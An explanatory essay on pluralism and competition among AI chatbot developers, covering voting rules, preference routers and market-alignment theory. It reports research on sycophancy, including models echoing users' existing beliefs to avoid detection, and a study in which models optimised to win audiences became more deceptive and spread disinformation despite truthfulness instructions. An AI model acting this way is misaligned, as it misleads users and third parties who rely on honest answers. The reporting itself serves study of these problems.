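If 50 developers all follow the majority and make their chatbots blunt, the 49 people who rank bluntness last have no alternative. If all 50 chatbots are tactful, nobody gets their last choice, but the 51 people who prefer bluntness can't find a blunt one. If 26 are blunt and 24 are tactful, everyone can have their first choice, provided they can tell the chatbots apart and switch. Competition might not produce such a mix.

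Sorensen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that unfairness increases when many decision makers rely on the same algorithm. For example, a job applicant rejected by one company's software may be accepted by another's, unless both companies use the same software.

The opposite is true of rules that protect other people, because a single image generator that imitates the illustrator can undo the refusals of the other 49. Agreement among developers is therefore most useful when people can't protect themselves by switching systems, and it does the most harm when they could have chosen for themselves. A shared public constitution, like the one from Anthropic's experiment, would push chatbots towards the same behaviour in both cases. Publishing the votes as well would let some developers serve the smaller group.

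### If each developer asks different people

In practice, developers collect feedback separately. Wang and colleagues note that the groups whose preferences shape general-purpose models are often undocumented and poorly defined.

If 50 developers each polled 1,001 random people from a population where 51 percent prefer the blunt reply and 49 percent the tactful one, and each followed the majority of its sample, about 37 would choose the blunt reply and 13 the tactful one because of sampling chance. If they used Borda count instead, nearly all would choose the tactful reply, because the blunt one wins only when more than two thirds of a sample prefer it. But a developer could easily reach two thirds by recruiting from an unusual group, such as programmers who like directness.

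Developers could also get different results from the same people. Each may use its own model to generate the answers being compared, and the result of a Borda count depends on which answers are included. If one developer's model never produces the evasive reply, its 100 people will choose the blunt one.

This accidental variety does little for small minorities. If 5% of people want something that everyone else rejects, they will almost certainly lose in all 50 polls. Asking more developers gives the minority more chances to be heard, but it doesn't improve their odds in any one poll.

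### If one person counts more than once

If each developer decides only about its own chatbot, the illustrator whose preference reaches 50 developers has one vote in each of 50 decisions, so she isn't counted twice in any of them. This is still unfair to people who reach fewer developers, because they have no say in the decisions of the developers they don't reach.

Developers can count people twice when they merge data from overlapping groups. Suppose a union asks its 40 members whether to ban imitating artists' styles, and a city asks a panel of 80 residents the same question. Twenty people belong to both groups. All the union members want a ban and nobody else does, so 40 of the 100 people support it. If a developer adds the two lists, it counts the 20 shared members twice and gets 60 votes for a ban and 60 against. Wu and Bodhwani point out more generally that overlapping groups can't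 be combined with the formula for separate ones, which weights each group's answers by its share of the population.

How much duplicate votes matter depends on the voting rule. In the haircut example, three duplicate votes from the 49 would reverse the majority between A and B. Under Borda count, A would need 48 duplicate votes from the 51 to win. Duplicate refusals don't cause this problem, because an actor who refuses voice cloning in three registries has still refused only the use of his own voice.

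Some duplication would be nearly impossible to detect. If a developer trains a chatbot partly on text from another developer's chatbot, the new chatbot also picks up the preferences of the people who gave feedback on the other one. Anyone who gave feedback to both developers then influences the new chatbot twice, but comparing lists of participants would show only that they took part in both.

A registry could prevent the simpler cases of double counting by giving each person a code and letting developers remove repeated codes. But if every developer sees the same code for a person, they can also combine what they know about that person. The registry could protect privacy better by removing duplicates itself and publishing only totals. However, totals would not show which answers came from the same person, so developers would lose information that can help reveal how preferences vary.

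## Does competition between AI developers give each user a system that fits?

No voting rule can give all 100 people in the haircut example the reply they like best, but two chatbots, one blunt and one tactful, can. With routing, people choose between such systems, or software chooses for them. Both methods depend on developers offering a suitable system, and developers have their own aims.

### Software that picks the model

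The simplest routers follow the user's instructions. With *Arch-Router* (2025), users describe kinds of request in plain terms and assign a model to each. The router only matches each new request to a description. The illustrator could use a chatbot she finds tactful for help with letters and another for travel questions, and later change either choice by editing one entry.

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) combines a large model such as ChatGPT with six small ones that represent different communities. The researchers trained the small models on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each small model writes a comment on the user's question. If the user asks for a particular perspective, the large model picks the comment that best reflects it and bases its answer on that comment.

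The researchers tested this on US survey questions by having the system predict the most common answer in a given group, such as people of one religion or income level. With ChatGPT as the large model, the system was right 56.4% of the time, compared with 53.1% for ChatGPT alone. A simpler version that used only one community model's comment for each question was right 46.0% of the time.

The main attraction of this design is that a neglected community can get its own model without anyone retraining the large one. In an experiment, adding a model trained on texts about African cultures moved the system's answers 6.7% closer to surveys from Nigeria and Kenya, while its fit with unrelated countries held steady. But the operator still decides which communities to add, and running every small model on every question costs more. Someone who belongs to several communities may find that none of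 the models represents her well.

Newer routers learn individual users' tastes. *PersonalizedRouter* (Dai and Feng, 2025) presents one that learns from each user's past choices and beat the best earlier methods by 15.38% and 9.83% in two kinds of simulation. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses about 115,000 comparisons from the website Arena, where visitors see answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The study estimates from these comparisons how much people's tastes differ, then simulates 1,000 users with ten models to choose from.

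Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the ten for the average user. Yet 53% of the simulated users would have been better off with another model, even if they had to use it for everything. The table shows how often users would prefer each method's answer to Gemini's ordinary one, so 50% means no improvement:

| Method | Preferred to Gemini's ordinary answer |
|---|---|
| Pick the best of ten models' answers for the average user | 54% |
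| Pick the best of ten models' answers for this user | 65% |
| Pick a model before any has answered, using the request and 40 of the user's past choices | 54% |
| Tell Gemini what this user likes | 68% |
| Give six models such instructions and pick the best answer, with or without them | 77% |

Knowing the user therefore helped much more than knowing only the request. But the 65% router had to generate ten answers and discard nine. Choosing among ten attempts by Gemini alone achieved about two thirds of the router's gain, because a model answers differently each time. Telling Gemini what the user liked worked about as well as routing, although 42% of the gain from these instructions came from added links, which counted even if they were broken.

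These percentages are predictions from estimated tastes, and no new users voted on the results. The tastes are mostly about style, such as length, emoji and tables. The average user likes tables, but 42% of users would prefer an answer without one. A router could learn whether the illustrator likes tables without learning anything about her views on imitation.

### How rivals with bad aims could serve a user well

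Routers can only choose from what developers offer. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked what developers would offer if each pursued its own interests. In one version of their model, every developer first commits to how its chatbot will converse, as companies roughly do when they release a trained model. The user compares the chatbots, picks the one that helps her most and acts on what she learns. Each developer cares about what she does, such as which product she buys, even if she used a rival's chatbot.

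They proved that she does nearly as well as she would with a developer that shared her aims exactly, as long as some mix of the developers' aims comes close to her own. With *k* developers, the condition is

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y.

- **a** is the user's action, and **y** is the true situation.
- **u** is the user's payoff, and **U₁** to **Uₖ** are the developers' payoffs.
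- **w₁** to **wₖ** are weights of zero or more, and **c** is any constant.
- **ε** (epsilon) is the largest error the mix makes.

The guarantee applies to every equilibrium, meaning a situation where no developer can gain by changing only its own chatbot. The user then gets at least what a perfectly aligned developer would have given her, minus 2ε.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers come from drug makers. Suppose drugs A and B are each right for half her patients, and each drug's maker runs a chatbot. The doctor gets 1 for prescribing the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Each maker also gets 1 when she is right, plus 2 whenever she prescribes its own drug. Each maker would therefore rather she wrongly prescribe its own drug, which gets it 2, than correctly prescribe its rival's, which gets it 1.

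| Right drug | Prescribed drug | Doctor | Maker of A | Maker of B | Makers' average minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The last column matches the doctor's payoff in every row, so the condition holds with both weights at ½, c = −1 and ε = 0.

Suppose the doctor always prescribes A because neither chatbot offers anything better. She is right half the time, and the average payoff is 2.5 for the maker of A and 0.5 for the maker of B. If the maker of B releases an honest chatbot, she switches to it, and that maker's average payoff rises to 2. The same reasoning rules out any other equilibrium in which she makes mistakes. The makers' payoffs add up to 4 when she is always right and to less when she isn't, so if she makes mistakes, at least one maker gets less than 2 and would gain by being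 honest.

The result depends on the two biases cancelling out. Suppose some patients need a third drug, C, whose maker has no chatbot. The makers of A and B both profit when the doctor gives these patients A or B instead. Even the best mix of their aims differs from hers by ½, so the theorem gives her no protection, since it guarantees her only 1 − 2 × ½ = 0.

### Many users with different aims

The doctor has a single set of aims, but real developers serve many people who disagree. In a follow-up, Collina and colleagues compare a *personalized* game, in which a chatbot can treat each user differently, with an *anonymous* game, in which it can't. Two conditions replace the single-user one:

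| Condition | What it requires | When it protects every user |
|---|---|---|
| Weak market alignment | Each developer's aims split into a separate part for each user, and a non-negative mix of the parts about a user reproduces that user's aims | In the personalized game |
| Strong market alignment | Each developer's aims are a non-negative mix of the users' own aims, and every user counts with at least one developer | Also in the anonymous game, if chatbots can reveal everything they know |

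Both conditions can hold approximately, with a weaker guarantee. Any market that meets the strong one also meets the weak one.

Personalization helps because a developer can improve its offer to one user without changing its offers to others. If a user is doing badly, some developer can gain by offering her a better deal, so the argument about the doctor holds for each user separately.

The anonymous game doesn't allow this. Suppose two bakeries are deciding what to bake for a festival, and developer A has invested in one and developer B in the other. Each developer gets 1 if its own bakery learns what will sell, and 3 if the rival bakery doesn't learn it and plays safe. If A's chatbot tells everyone what will sell, A gets 1 instead of 3, so A keeps quiet. B does the same, so neither bakery learns what will sell, even though the weak condition holds.

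With personalization, A can tell only its own bakery and get 4. B has the same incentive, so both bakeries find out, and each developer ends up with 1. Collina and colleagues compare this to an older result in economics, in which companies that can set a different price for each customer lose their profits by competing.

A chatbot without accounts could recover some of this benefit by first asking who the user is. Collina and colleagues show that, under the strong condition, developers have a reason to ask if one round of conversation isn't too valuable, and users gain nothing by lying.

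### When a second user makes the first worse off

New users can also disrupt a market that was working well. Collina and colleagues prove this with one developer and two users, and this example uses their numbers. The illustrator can sell her prints at one of two fairs. Only one will be busy, with equal chances for each, and the chatbot can identify which. She gets 1 at the busy fair, 0 at the empty one and 2/3 from selling online. Without advice she sells online, because picking a fair at random would get her only 1/2 on average. The developer gets half of whatever she gets, so it has its chatbot tell her which fair will be busy.

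Then a second illustrator with the same options starts using the chatbot. The developer wants him to sell online, perhaps because it owns the online shop, and gets 1/2 if he does. Its income from the first illustrator now counts for half as much, so it gets 1/4 from her if she goes to the busy fair and 1/6 if she sells online.

| What the chatbot does | First illustrator | Second illustrator | Developer |
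|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the first, before the second arrives | 1 | – | 1/2 |
| Tells both | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Tells neither | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3 |
| Tells only the first | 1 | 2/3 | 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 |

If the chatbot has to treat both illustrators alike, the developer does best by telling neither. The first illustrator's payoff then falls from 1 to 2/3, although her own situation hasn't changed. Vague hints wouldn't help the developer either, since it loses whenever the second illustrator goes to a fair.

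With personalization, the developer would tell only the first illustrator. She keeps her payoff of 1. Collina and colleagues prove that original users keep their payoffs in general, but the newcomer has no such protection. The example shows that the guarantee can fail but not how often it would, because there is no rival developer that could win over either illustrator.

### Do the conditions hold for real opinions?

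Collina and colleagues tested their conditions on OpinionQA, a dataset that pairs Americans' survey answers with those of language models. Demographic groups represented the users, and language models the developers. The more people in a group chose an answer, the more that answer was worth to the group. The researchers looked for the mix of models, with no negative weights, that best reproduced each group's answers, and tested it on questions they hadn't used to find the mix.

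A mix fitted the groups substantially better than the best single model did. Adding models improved the fit, though each addition helped less than the one before. The error for the strong condition was about 30% to 40% larger than for the weak one, although the two errors measure slightly different things.

Very conservative people were consistently the hardest political group to fit. The hardest religious group was Protestants in the 2017 survey and agnostics in the 2021 survey. Mormon and Jewish respondents relied heavily on particular models, so they might have the most to lose if a developer withdrew one of those models.

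Under the strong condition, a user's possible loss also grows if no developer gives that user much weight. The possible loss is twice the error times a multiplier. With a single model, the multiplier for the worst-served political group ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000. Because payoffs run from 0 to 1, a user has no guarantee if the error exceeds about 0.07, even when the multiplier is 7. Adding one or two models greatly reduced the multiplier.

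These results are weak evidence of how real developers behave. The language models weren't competing for users, and the test assumes that a model's answers reflect its developer's aims. But a company can build a chatbot with moderate opinions and still want its users to buy more.

The researchers also measured average error, but the theorems depend on the worst case. Suppose a mix is off by 0.05 on 99 questions and by 0.5 on one. Its root-mean-square error, the average they used, is about 0.07, but the guarantee depends on the 0.5. A small average error is therefore necessary for a strong guarantee but not sufficient.

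### Can users tell which system serves them best?

In the theory, users know how much each chatbot would help them, use it perfectly and draw the right conclusions. But someone who asks a chatbot about her taxes may not discover a mistake for years, if ever. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) analyses a company that wants its model to look as reliable on her subject as on the subjects it advertises, and shows that completely truthful answers are never the company's best policy, however often she checks.

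Which way a model distorts its answers depends on how the user checks them. Reliable models can depart further from what she already believes because they have better evidence, so an unreliable model can look better by exaggerating. But if she mainly checks answers that surprise her, an unreliable model can escape detection by staying close to her existing opinion. This produces sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they already believe. Competition doesn't remove the problem, because users choose the assistant they *believe* is best.

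Experimental evidence is more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest or share money, and let some of them consult a chatbot first. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the person's initial leaning. Its advice still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations.

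People also found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. The average model was about as sycophantic as the one in the experiment, so competition doesn't seem to be making the problem worse, but it hasn't solved it. No mix of models can cancel a bias that all developers share, as with the drug makers and drug C.

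Users must also be able to switch services. In the simulation by Fradkin and colleagues, a router that learned a user's tastes raised its win rate against Gemini from 53% to 60% over 40 comparisons. A user who moved to another service would lose that progress without a portable profile such as the Human Context Protocol. Fradkin and colleagues warn that if people stay with one developer, the industry may build for the average taste and neglect less common ones. Routers would make switching easier, but whoever runs a popular router could use its fees or default rankings to favour certain developers.

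### Are the systems different enough?

Having 50 chatbots to choose from doesn't help users much if they all give the same answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared different models' answers to 100 open-ended requests and found average similarities of 71% to 82%. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objected that these numbers mean little without a proper comparison. The 2025 study had compared them with the similarity between answers to different requests, which are naturally less alike, and had not measured how much people's answers resemble each other.

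*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) added that human comparison and found that most pairs of models were more alike than pairs of people. Switching models still produced more variety than asking the same model again. The similarity score was 0.750 between models and 0.857 between repeated answers from one model.

Similarity between models' values matters more for market alignment than similarity between their wording. In the Community Alignment survey, from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), leading models differed in values much less than people did, which is discouraging. The OpinionQA test is more encouraging, but the language models it covered are several years old. Today's users can probably find a chatbot with the right style more easily than one with the right outlook. Someone whose outlook no developer shares could try telling a chatbot what she wants,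 but this works only as far as the developer allows.

### People who don't choose the system

The theorems' guarantees are for users, and each user's payoff depends only on what that user does. The guarantees don't cover harm to anyone else, such as the illustrator when a customer wants a picture in her style. A developer perfectly aligned with that customer would supply the picture, and competition would reward the developer for it.

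El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, warn that competition can reward deception. They trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the researchers told the models to stay truthful. In these cases the model's user is the seller or the candidate, who gets what they want while the audience is misled. Real customers may be harder to fool than simulated ones, especially if they deal with the same seller again.

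Some people use a system every day that someone else chose. A nurse must use the assistant her hospital bought, and a pupil the one his school picked. Competition affects them only through the buyer, so the nurse's preferences matter if the hospital asks her before it renews the contract.

Some people are affected by an AI system they never use. When an employer screens applications with AI, the employer is the user, so developers compete to suit the employer. A rejected applicant can't choose to have a rival's software screen her application instead. The employer may still want a fair system because it worries about missing good candidates or because the law requires one. But if it prefers fast and cheap screening, more competition between developers will make screening faster and cheaper, whatever the applicants would have chosen.
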